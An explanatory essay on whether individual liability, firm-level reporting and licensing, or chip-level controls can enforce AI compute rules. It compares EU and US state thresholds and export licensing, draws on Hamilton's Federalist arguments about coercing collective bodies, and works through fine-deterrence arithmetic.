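# Whether individual liability or chip-level controls can enforce AI compute rules

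## What AI compute rules require and whom they act on

AI compute rules are legal duties and limits tied to the computing power, or "compute", that developers use for advanced artificial intelligence. Compute refers both to the specialised chips and to the amount of calculation developers do with them when training or running a model. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The European Union and three American states have passed laws that put extra duties on developers who use more than a stated amount of compute to train a model. Legislators and researchers have proposed stricter measures, including caps on training and outright bans.

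AI compute rules can act on the company that trains a model, the people who run that company, the cloud provider that rents out chips, or the chips themselves. The choice matters because of an old objection to commands addressed to collective bodies, such as states. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1787 that courts cannot enforce these commands, and that they end up either imposed by force or ignored. Supporters of personal liability and supporters of controls inside chips each believe their approach avoids this problem.

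### Why governments reach for compute

A developer builds an AI model from data, algorithms and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is by far the easiest of the three for a government to control. Data and algorithms are easy to copy once published or stolen. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object that only one user can occupy at a time, and whoever holds it can deny others access, if necessary by unplugging it.

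Chips are also easy to count, and large collections of them are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before adding networking, storage and cooling. Its building needs permits and a power connection. Few companies can supply the parts. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, the kind that does most AI work. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced production processes in 2020, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Those shares date from 2020 to 2023, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this concentration may not last.

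All this makes hardware easy to find, but it does much less to show what the hardware is doing. A satellite image can show a data centre but not whether its chips are training a language model or simulating the weather. An operator could also hide the data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Some dangerous models may need little compute, and Sastry and colleagues name narrow, specialised systems as a risk that compute rules would miss.

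### Counting a training run

The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations its chips perform, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed.

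The total for a run comes from a multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip × utilisation × seconds of running time

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the chips reach in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Take 20,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second each, close to the H100's rating for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Suppose they reach 40% of that peak and run for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Then:

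20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This run would pass 10^25 FLOP after about two weeks and 10^26 FLOP after about 145 days. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would pass 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

The number of chips and their peak rate appear on an invoice, but utilisation and running time come from the operator's own logs. An outsider who has counted the 20,000 chips and watched the building for 90 days can calculate the most computation the cluster could have done, about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That maximum shows only that the developer might have crossed 10^26 FLOP.

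### The thresholds in current law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty begins. Two numbers dominate.

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of 27 July 2026). Its developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In its questions and answers on these models, the Commission says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced systems, and estimates that training one costs tens of millions. A lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines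 on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

California, New York and Illinois set their compute thresholds at 10^26 operations. California adopted that figure in September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses it too, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as following the same core template. All three laws reserve their heavier duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

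No federal compute threshold is in force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set one at 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, would use the same number. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the sponsors were still rewriting the bill in late November.

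The American state laws and the European rules count compute slightly differently. The state laws count the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The European recital, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reprints, also names the generation of synthetic data, meaning text or images that one model produces to train another. A developer that uses a lot of compute to generate synthetic data could therefore have a larger total under the European rules than under California's for the same model.

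Neither number marks a point at which models become dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues recommend using a threshold as a filter that picks out the few models that deserve a closer look and spares universities and small companies the paperwork. A major advantage of compute thresholds is that developers can estimate the figure before training starts, but the thresholds become outdated. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a doubling time of about six months for the compute in frontier training runs. At that pace, the frontier moves from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 20 months, while better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. The Commission can amend the European threshold, and from 2027 a California agency must recommend each year whether to change the state's definitions. The agency must consider, among other things, whether anyone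 other than the developer can verify that a model falls under the law.

### Reports, licences, caps and bans

Compute rules come in four kinds:

- A reporting rule obliges someone to tell the authorities or the public about a model, a training run or a cluster of chips.
- A licensing rule forbids an act, such as exporting a chip, until an authority has given permission.
- A cap allows an activity up to a fixed amount of compute.
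- A ban forbids the activity altogether.

The threshold laws above are mainly reporting rules, although they also require large developers to write and follow safety plans. None limits the size of a model, so a company may train at 10^27 FLOP if it publishes what the law requires. New York's law is a little closer to licensing, since a large developer may not operate there without a current disclosure statement on file, but the developer need only file the statement and pay a fee. US export controls on chips are true licensing rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress to tighten them through the year-end defence bill.

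Caps and bans on training remain proposals. Sastry and colleagues discuss a cap that would physically limit the connections between chips, so that nobody could link enough of them for a very large training run. Ideas in Congress range from compulsory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

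How much enforcement has to achieve depends on the kind of rule. If a company misses a reporting deadline, it can still file the report, and the regulator has lost only time. But a company that trains past a compute cap has a finished model, which it can copy and move, unlike the data centre, and a later fine does not take that model away. Caps and bans therefore depend on stopping the breach before or during the training run, which is a large part of the appeal of chip-level controls.

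### From the chip designer to the AI developer

AI compute rules could apply when a chip is designed and when it is manufactured. Nvidia, for example, designs chips and writes their firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages them. A government could require the designer to include a function that reports or limits how a chip is used. TSMC then manufactures the chips. At this stage, an authority could count the chips produced and record them in a registry. It could also restrict chipmaking equipment, as US controls already do.

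A server maker mounts the chip in a machine, often with seven others, and could record which serial numbers went to which buyer. A distributor then sells the server. A sale abroad may need an export licence, depending on the destination and the chip's performance, which US rules measure as "total processing performance". Distribution is also the stage most exposed to diversion, in which someone moves a lawfully sold chip to a buyer or country that the licence does not cover.

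Next, the chip goes into a data centre, which inspectors could visit and where power companies could report unusual demand. Its owner may use it or rent it out. A cloud customer can use the chip from another country without importing anything, so a rule at this stage would require the provider to check who its customers are and what they are doing. Finally, the AI developer runs the training job, and the threshold laws apply to the developer.

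Control passes down this supply chain with possession of the chip, so once the server ships, the designer and the foundry cannot control the chip unless someone has built in a way to do so. One company can also fill several of these roles. Google designs AI chips, runs data centres, sells cloud services and trains models. A rule that relies on the provider to monitor the developer is much weaker when both are part of the same company.

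### The four targets

Advocates have settled on four points in this chain where rules could apply. Some would target firms, hoping that fines, audits and the threat of losing a licence will make a company police its own staff. Advocates of individual liability expect more from threatening a named executive with a ban or prison, because that person cannot pass the penalty on to shareholders. Supporters of chip-level controls want hardware that stops working or slows down when its holder lacks permission, so that nobody has to win a court case first. Others would regulate cloud providers and data centres as gatekeepers, hoping that a few large companies will see most big training runs and can refuse service to the unlawful ones.

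Most serious proposals combine liability with chip-level controls. Liability for firms or individuals requires evidence and a willing prosecutor, while a chip control has to withstand tampering by an owner with physical access to the chip and plenty of time.

### Who owes the duty, who detects the breach, who bears the penalty

Arguments about whom AI compute rules target often fail to distinguish who must comply, who would notice a failure to comply, and who bears the consequences. These can be three different parties under a single rule.

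New York's statute places the duty on the developer. The developer also supplies most of the evidence, because it must report a critical safety incident to an office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of establishing that one has occurred. Members of the public can report incidents too. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The statute defines a "person" to include individuals as well as companies, but these penalties apply to businesses with more than $500 million in revenue, not to their executives.

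The developer's duties do not fall on the cloud company that hosted the training run. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only hosts other people's models is not a frontier developer under New York's law. Yet the host may hold the best records of the run. Ansari notes that providers already log chip-hours, chip types and power draw for billing. He rates this data as usable today, though it misses chips that a developer owns and runs that a customer spreads over several providers. Ansari also found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report.

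Illinois gives an outside auditor part of the job of detecting violations. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out this yearly independent audit as the step that California and New York did not take. Under the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires and pays the auditor but may not make payment depend on the result, and the auditor sees unredacted documents. This improves on self-reporting, but the duty to hire an auditor begins only once a company qualifies as a large frontier developer, so a company that undercounts its FLOP and reports a total below the threshold is never audited.

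Under export licensing, the exporter must get the licence, but diversion usually happens later, through a buyer or reseller whom the exporter may never have met. The rules depend on someone detecting the diversion, and Ansari points out that the controls themselves provide no means of doing so.

A chip-level control would require the designer to build in a function that lets the chip detect violations. Whoever held the chip when it slowed down or stopped would bear the loss. That could be a smuggler or a hospital that bought the server second-hand in good faith, and no court would have found either at fault. Similarly, shareholders bear the cost of a fine on a company, while the manager who approved the unreported run may keep their job and salary.

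## Why it is hard to coerce a collective body

During the campaign to ratify the US Constitution, Alexander Hamilton argued against addressing commands to collective bodies. In late 1787 the thirteen states still belonged to a loose union under the Articles of Confederation. The union's Congress could decide how many soldiers and how much money it needed, but it could not raise either from citizens. It could only send each state government a demand, called a requisition, and the states complied less and less. *The Federalist Papers*, a series of newspaper essays by Hamilton, Jay and Madison, blamed this on the design of the union and urged readers to replace it. The argument about enforcement is in Nos. 15 and 16, by Hamilton, and No. 20, which the published text credits to both Hamilton and Madison.

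### War or neglect

Hamilton argues in Federalist No. 15 that a law must include a penalty for disobedience, and that a command without one is only advice. By that definition, the resolutions of Congress were in practice only recommendations, even though they were formally laws.

Hamilton then says that a penalty can be inflicted only by courts and their officers or by soldiers. Court officers can arrest a person or sell his goods, but Hamilton thought it evident that they could do nothing comparable to a state. If a court passed sentence on Virginia, soldiers would have to carry it out. So a union that commands only its member governments must respond to every breach by either making war on the member or letting the breach pass.

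Federalist No. 16 argues that waging war on states in default would require a large standing army, and that the union could never pay for one strong enough to control the biggest states. Several states would usually be in default at the same time and would band together. A large state could also win over its neighbours or call in a foreign power. Hamilton expected the first such war to dissolve the union.

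He thought neglect more likely. States that had paid their share would not want to fight those that had not, and would find it easier to stop paying too. By his account, this was already happening. Some states fell short, others asked why they should contribute more than their share, and each in turn withdrew its support. Congress also had trouble showing that a breach deserved punishment. A state that sent no money could always claim to have none, and Congress could rarely be sure enough that the state was unwilling rather than unable to pay to justify force.

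The historical cases only partly fit this argument. In Federalist No. 20, Hamilton and Madison describe the United Netherlands, where each province owed a quota and some never paid. The union had more than once collected the shortfall "at the point of the bayonet". It could do this because one province, Holland, was stronger than all the others, and several of the rest were too small to resist. Hamilton and Madison argue that this would be impossible among members of equal strength. An earlier essay describes Donauwörth, a free city that the Holy Roman Empire outlawed after its people attacked an abbot. The Duke of Bavaria arrived with 10,000 troops to enforce the sentence, revived an old family claim to the city and annexed it.

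Advocates chose these examples, and some of them count against their case. The Dutch union had lasted well over a century by 1787, and the Swiss cantons held together without a common treasury or army. The essays attribute this to dangerous neighbours and, in the Dutch case, to Holland's dominance. That explanation is plausible, but it implies that a union of collective bodies can survive when one member is strong enough to lead it or when all its members fear the same enemy.

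### Inaction and open resistance

Hamilton's remedy was a national government that acted on citizens directly, through its own courts. He expected critics to object that a hostile state could still obstruct national law, and that the dispute would come down to force as before.

In Federalist No. 16, Hamilton argues that a state can disobey more easily when national measures depend on its legislature than when national officers apply the law directly to individuals. Under the Articles of Confederation, a requisition produced money only if the state legislature acted to raise it. The legislature could defeat the measure by not acting, or by passing something that looked like compliance but achieved nothing, and the public might never notice. If a national officer instead collects a tax from a merchant at the dock, the state has to pass a law against the officer or arrest him to stop the collection.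 Everyone can see this resistance, judges can declare it unconstitutional, and citizens can take sides.

This change removes the easy, quiet way of disobeying, but Hamilton did not claim that it makes defiance impossible. The change works only if the judges have not joined in the defiance and the public supports the constitution, and he admitted that no form of government can guard against a revolt that spreads through a whole nation.

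Even a court with complete power over someone may be unable to enforce a rule that takes effect only when that person acts, if nobody else can tell that they haven't acted. This problem of inaction arises whether or not courts can coerce only people.

### Why governments obey rules without an enforcer

By Hamilton's definition, a rule with no penalty for breaking it is only advice, and that would include the limits on the federal government in the US Constitution he was defending. No higher authority can punish that government for a breach, and its own courts control neither the army nor the budget. Goldsmith and Levinson (2009), in *Law for States*, argue that constitutional and international law share this weakness because both try to bind the state, which is normally the enforcer. Yet powerful people do follow some of these rules. American presidents leave office after their second term,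 and populous states accept having no more senators than small ones.

The US Constitution let the union enforce its laws without going through the states, but it also created a stronger government that nobody outside could coerce. Madison dismissed written limits on government as "parchment barriers" unless officials had their own reasons to defend them, and he hoped that ambitious people in each branch would restrain the other branches.

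Goldsmith and Levinson collect several explanations of why states obey rules without an enforcer. Realists in international relations think states mostly just do what they would have done without the rules. For example, many countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had no interest in nuclear weapons or could not have built them. Constructivists think rules change what governments want, as officials come to see compliance as part of what a proper state does.

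A third group, the institutionalists, argue that states comply because they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose two states each gain 3 a year while both keep an agreement. A state that cheats gains 5 that year, but the other side then stops cooperating and each gets only 1 a year. The cheating state gains an extra 2 once and loses 2 in every later year, so it ends up worse off if the agreement would otherwise have lasted more than one further year. This result depends heavily on how quickly the other side notices and how much the cheating state gains. If the other side takes five years to notice, the cheating state gains an extra 10 before losing anything. If a single breach brings 23 instead of 5, the punishment has to last ten years to cancel the gain.

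Goldsmith and Levinson take no position on how well any of this works in practice, though they expect compliance to be harder where the parties' interests and values differ more. Hamilton would largely have agreed. He accepted that independent nations make treaties and sometimes keep them, but complained that they stop when an immediate interest conflicts with them. His definition is too narrow, since some rules without penalties do guide behaviour. But these are mostly rules that the parties want to keep anyway, or that they value because they expect a long future together.

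### Outcasting

A penalty does not require a court or an army. In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) describe another method, which they define as denying the disobedient "the benefits of social cooperation and membership". Without using force, the other members can stop trading with the offender, paying it, or letting it vote.

The example of the World Health Organization is close to Hamilton's own problem. Member states owe the organization yearly contributions. If a state does not pay, the organization's assembly can suspend that state's vote and services. The World Trade Organization has no police and leaves the penalty to its members. When its dispute body rules against a state, it can authorise the injured state to withdraw trade benefits from the offender.

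Outcasting is harder when a treaty protects something everyone shares. A country that breaks the Montreal Protocol, the agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, still enjoys the ozone layer the others protect. The others can hardly retaliate by releasing more of the chemicals. The treaty's designers therefore attached a separate benefit, trade, which the members can take away. The parties decide together to suspend an offender's trading rights, and all of them must then apply the restriction. Hathaway and Shapiro see this as a general technique in which drafters tie a rule that creates no private benefit to one that does.

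The method also works inside the United States against state governments, the kind of body Hamilton thought only an army could coerce. As Hathaway and Shapiro point out, when a state fails to enforce federal law, Washington cuts its federal funding rather than invading, and the state must then reduce services or raise taxes. In *The Federalist Papers*, No. 21, Hamilton lists the "suspension or divestiture of privileges" among the penalties that Congress lacked. He leaves it out of No. 15, where he presents a choice between courts and arms. With that penalty available, a government has an option besides war and neglect.

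But Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that outcasting has limits. It works only if there is cooperation to withdraw, so it had little effect on Burma, which was already isolated in 2011. It also depends on detecting the breach. Rules against dumping oil at sea were hard to enforce for years because inspectors could not trace a slick to a ship. A group that casts out too many members can also destroy the cooperation it meant to protect.

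Withholding a benefit sometimes also requires force. If the other members supply the benefit, such as trade or aid, they can simply stop. But if the benefit is permission to do something, the offender may go ahead without it. Hathaway and Shapiro give the example of a port that forbids a substandard oil tanker to sail. If the captain sails anyway, the port needs someone to seize the ship.

Outcasting gives a union's members a penalty short of war, but its most serious limit is that they may be unwilling to use it on a powerful member they need. Antigua won a trade case against the United States over internet gambling, and an arbitrator allowed it to suspend obligations worth $21 million a year, a small fraction of what it had asked for. Antigua had not suspended any when Hathaway and Shapiro wrote. In 2007 it bought 58.2% of its imports from the United States and sold 23.5% of its exports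 there, so retaliation would probably have hurt Antigua more than the United States. More generally, the more a member contributes, the more the others lose by excluding it, and they may prefer to overlook the breach. This is very close to the neglect that Hamilton predicted.

### Companies are easier to reach than states

Hamilton claimed that courts can coerce only people, but he was writing about "bodies politic, or communities, or States", and the claim is much weaker for companies. A company holds its property, bank accounts and contracts under the law of the country whose courts judge it. A court can order a bank to freeze the company's money, dissolve the company, or send officers to seize its equipment without facing a militia.

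When a court does this, it still acts through people, by giving orders to bankers, bailiffs, registrars and directors who could each face a personal penalty for refusing. Hamilton was right that a court's power ultimately depends on its power over individuals. But if he is read as talking about every kind of collective body, he was wrong to think that a body can always shield its members and property from that power. A state often can because it has its own officials, courts and loyal citizens, but a company operating under a government it doesn't control usually can't.

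Goldsmith and Levinson quote J. L. Brierly, a scholar of international law, who observed that domestic law copes well with individuals because each is weak relative to society, but less well once people combine. They reply that a stable state can coerce most of the actors in its territory most of the time, but they accept that a weak state may fail against drug cartels or economically influential corporations. A company may also keep its money and equipment abroad, where a domestic court order has no direct effect. Hamilton's problem therefore also applies to companies that are too strong for the government concerned or out of its reach.

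### Who pays for a company's punishment

A company is hard to punish even when a court can easily reach it. Wright, an Ohio judge writing in 1988, quoted Lord Thurlow's old remark that a corporation has "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". The law professor Coffee took the title of *No Soul To Damn* (1981) from the same remark and asked how anyone could punish a corporation effectively.

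When a company is fined, its shareholders bear the loss first, including those who bought their shares after the breach. Workers bear part of it if the company cuts jobs to cover the fine, and customers may bear part if the company has few competitors and can raise prices. A larger fine mostly increases these groups' losses, and the managers who chose the breach may have left by the time the company pays.

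A fine also can't take more than the company has, which limits how much it can deter. Suppose a company expects to gain $50 million from a breach and thinks it has a one in ten chance of getting caught. The fine has to exceed $500 million before the breach looks like a bad bet, because one tenth of $500 million is $50 million. If the whole company is worth $200 million, even a fine that takes everything it has is too small.

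Hamilton's remarks about human nature also apply to companies, because they don't depend on sovereignty. In Federalist No. 15, he observes that people in groups do things they would be ashamed to do alone, because the disgrace "is to be divided among a number". When a decision passes through an engineering team, a legal department and a board, each person may feel only slightly responsible.

Some critics go further and reject the idea of corporate guilt. Alschuler, quoted in CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), compares blaming a corporation to blaming a dagger. This is an objection to punishing companies on the grounds that they deserve it. It matters less if the purpose is to change behaviour, since a fine can give shareholders a reason to demand better management whether or not the company is morally guilty.

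Coffee still argued that a sensible policy has to punish the firm as well as the individual who made the decision. If courts punished only the manager, the firm could keep the profit and hire a replacement. *No Soul to Damn* considers several ways to make corporate punishment work better, including bad publicity and an "equity fine", which a company pays in newly issued shares instead of cash. An equity fine costs the existing shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company, but the company keeps the cash to pay its staff.

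Coffee also considered penalties meant to stop a company from reoffending, such as court-supervised probation. In *Incapacitating Criminal Corporations*, Thomas (2018) argues that the impossibility of jailing a corporation does not rule out incapacitation, the aim of making an offender unable to reoffend, in corporate criminal law. Such restrictions can address the conduct more directly than a fine does, but they require someone to monitor the company, and closing part of its business can hurt workers and customers more than a fine would.

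### Four tests for AI compute rules

Hamilton's argument and the replies to it suggest four questions to ask about any firm, person, chip or cloud provider that a compute rule might act on.

1. Can a court reach the target? The court needs the person, the property or the business within its territory, and a government strong enough to back its orders. A cloud provider with data centres in the country is easy to reach. A developer with its staff, chips and money abroad is not, and a foreign state that has signed an AI treaty is in much the same position as Hamilton's thirteen states. Nobody can put a chip on trial, so a court has to give its orders to the chip's owner or designer.

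2. Does the penalty fall on those who chose the breach? A prison sentence for the executive who approved an illegal training run does, if the prosecutor has the right executive. A fine on the developer may miss them, and so may a chip shutdown if the chip has changed hands since the breach.

3. Can the target defeat the rule by doing nothing? A developer can defeat a reporting duty by staying silent if nobody else knows that a report is due. Some proposed chip-level controls reverse this. The chip would need a signed permission, renewed at intervals, to run at full capacity, so an owner who did nothing would end up with a slow chip. To break the rule, the owner would have to tamper with the hardware. That is active resistance in Hamilton's sense, but it can take place in a locked building, without the publicity that he relied on to deter it.

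4. Can the enforcer afford to impose the penalty? Congress in 1787 could not pay for the army that enforcement would have required, and Antigua had permission to retaliate against the United States but depended on it for most of its imports. A government may have full legal power to close an AI company and still hesitate if its own agencies use that company's models or its economy relies on that company's chips.

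## The case for holding firms to licences and reports

Most compute rules apply to firms, either the company that sells the chips or the company that trains the model. The best argument for this is that a developer holds the relevant records, has money to pay a penalty and can change its own practice. Its records include logs of its training runs, accounts of its spending on chips and electricity, and its safety tests and the emails about them. If its security is poor, the company can hire more guards, restrict access to the model and delay a release, while few of its employees could order all of that alone.

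A case against a company is simpler to prove than a case against one of its managers. If a developer fails to file a required report, the regulator has to establish how much compute the developer used and that no report arrived, but not who made the decision or what that person knew. The company also usually outlasts the careers of the people who made the decision.

Licensing adds the power to refuse permission in advance, regardless of a company's wealth. It also requires exporters to act, since they may not ship without first getting a licence.

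### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of AI chips. Exporters first classify their product under a code. The relevant codes are 3A090 for advanced chips, 4A090 for computers that contain them, and related codes ending in ".z" for products that belong under another heading but meet the same specifications (Holland & Knight, 2026). The code depends mainly on total processing performance, which is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000, above the 4,800 that is enough for the strictest entry, 3A090.a.

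The exporter then checks the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restored licence requirements for three such groups. It also extended them to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS cited the risk of diversion through those five countries. Buyers there with a US headquarters or parent company can qualify for an exemption, but the exporter must report the sale. The rule also requires licences for chips for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

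In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that a sale needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the buyer is located. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces this requirement to November 2023. An exporter therefore needs a licence to sell to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Paris, but may not need one to sell to a French company there.

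If a sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which decides under a published review policy. An applicant facing a "presumption of denial" should expect a refusal, while under case-by-case review officials weigh the particular sale. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026.

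The January rule, published in the Federal Register, sets conditions for approval. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States, so a company that ships 400,000 units of a chip for US use could send at most 200,000 to China and Macau. Production for China must not take foundry capacity away from American customers. The receiving company must run strict checks on its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

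The last condition shows what a licence can achieve that a plain prohibition cannot. The government has no officers inside a Chinese data centre, but it can make the buyer's checks a term of the sale. A buyer that wants next year's chips has a reason to carry out those checks. The incentive weakens if the buyer expects to be refused next year anyway, or can buy similar chips elsewhere.

Exporters that breach US export controls can face penalties including imprisonment, fines and loss of export privileges, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, says the Commerce Department has sole responsibility for investigating violations and enforcing the controls.

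### How a reporting duty works

Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts to train a model above the state's compute threshold. The definition includes compute that the company intends to use, so its duties can begin on the first day of a training run. The company is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also passed the revenue test in the previous calendar year.

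The statute, which AGORA reproduces, requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework that covers how it tests for dangerous capabilities, protects the model's weights from theft, and handles risks from using the model internally. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

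The company must also follow its framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. Several developers had already published such documents voluntarily, and the law makes those commitments binding. But the company still decides what to commit to. It is much harder to show that a firm has broken a commitment to "appropriate" testing than one that names the tests and the score at which the firm will stop, so the penalty may encourage vaguer frameworks.

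By the time it releases a model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

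The enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly requires a yearly audit to assess internal controls, including whether the developer has appointed senior staff to carry out the framework and given them enough power to do so. This requirement uses one of the main advantages of targeting firms, which is that only a company can reorganise itself. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

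The penalty section in all three state laws applies only to large frontier developers. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations but had less than $500 million in revenue the year before must still publish a basic report at release and report incidents. The section sets no fine for failing to do so, which makes those duties only advice by Hamilton's definition. A new laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sold very little would be such a company.

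### The four laws compared

| Law | Compute threshold | Main duties | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Assess and reduce systemic risk; report serious incidents | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models; report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
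| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Similar to California's, with 72 hours for incidents and a disclosure statement | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Similar to New York's, with a yearly independent audit | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

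New York and Illinois also charge a developer $1,000 for each day it operates without the required disclosure statement, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) and the engrossed bill from the Illinois General Assembly. A full year of these charges comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to file.

Earlier versions of the American laws had larger maximum fines. Amendments to California's SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to the present figures before its law took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the compute for a first violation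 and 30% for later ones, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes. For a $500 million training run, those caps would have been $50 million and $150 million.

### Two federal rules that did not last

Executive Order 14110, which set the federal compute threshold, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. It told the Commerce Department to require companies training models above the threshold to submit reports that included their safety test results. Commerce proposed detailed regulations in September 2024 but had not finished them when the order was revoked four months later.

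The AI Diffusion Rule was a much larger attempt at licensing. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, on terms that varied by country tier, and it added a control on the weights of some advanced models. It also created new exceptions to make exports easier to destinations that raised no security concerns.

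Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Pillsbury, a law firm, wrote that this left companies to judge for themselves the risk of not complying. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office to decide whether the press release was a "rule" under the law that governs Congress's review of regulations.

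Exporters were also unsure about an older control, because the Diffusion Rule had moved part of the 2023 licence requirement to another section of the regulations. They asked whether that part had lapsed too, and BIS said in the May 2026 guidance that it had not. BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule only in November 2026, 18 months after the press release.

In both cases, courts had jurisdiction over the companies, but the executive dropped the rule anyway. A new administration can withdraw an order or regulation as quickly as the previous one made it. The state laws are statutes, so only a legislature or a court can remove them, but they face federal pressure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally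 burdensome" national standard.

### When a fine deters

Suppose a company cares only about its expected profit. It will obey a rule if

probability of punishment × fine > gain from the breach

A developer with a yearly turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine under the EU AI Act of 3% of that, or €600 million. If a breach is worth €1 billion to the company, it still profits by €400 million even if detection is certain. If the breach is worth €100 million, the maximum fine deters it only if the chance of punishment is greater than 100/600, or one in six. If the regulator usually imposes a quarter of the maximum, or €150 million, the chance of punishment must be greater than two in three.

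The European fine depends on the company's size, not its gain from the breach. A conglomerate with a turnover of €300 billion faces a fine of up to €9 billion, which would deter the €1 billion breach if the chance of being fined were above one in nine. A young developer with a turnover of €200 million faces at most €15 million. The fine is therefore smallest relative to the possible gain for a developer with low sales and a very promising model.

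American export law handles this better. The Export Control Reform Act sets the maximum civil penalty at a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Suppose an exporter makes a 60% profit on an illegal sale of chips worth $100 million. It gains $60 million and risks a $200 million penalty, so the penalty deters if the chance of punishment is above 30%. At the same profit margin, that threshold stays at 30% for a larger sale because the profit and the maximum penalty grow in proportion.

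The state fines look small by comparison. In New York, a developer would need to commit 34 violations before its maximum penalties reached $100 million. But the gain from breaking a reporting rule can also be small. If an honest report costs $300,000 to prepare, a $1 million fine deters a company from skipping it as long as the chance of punishment is above 30%.

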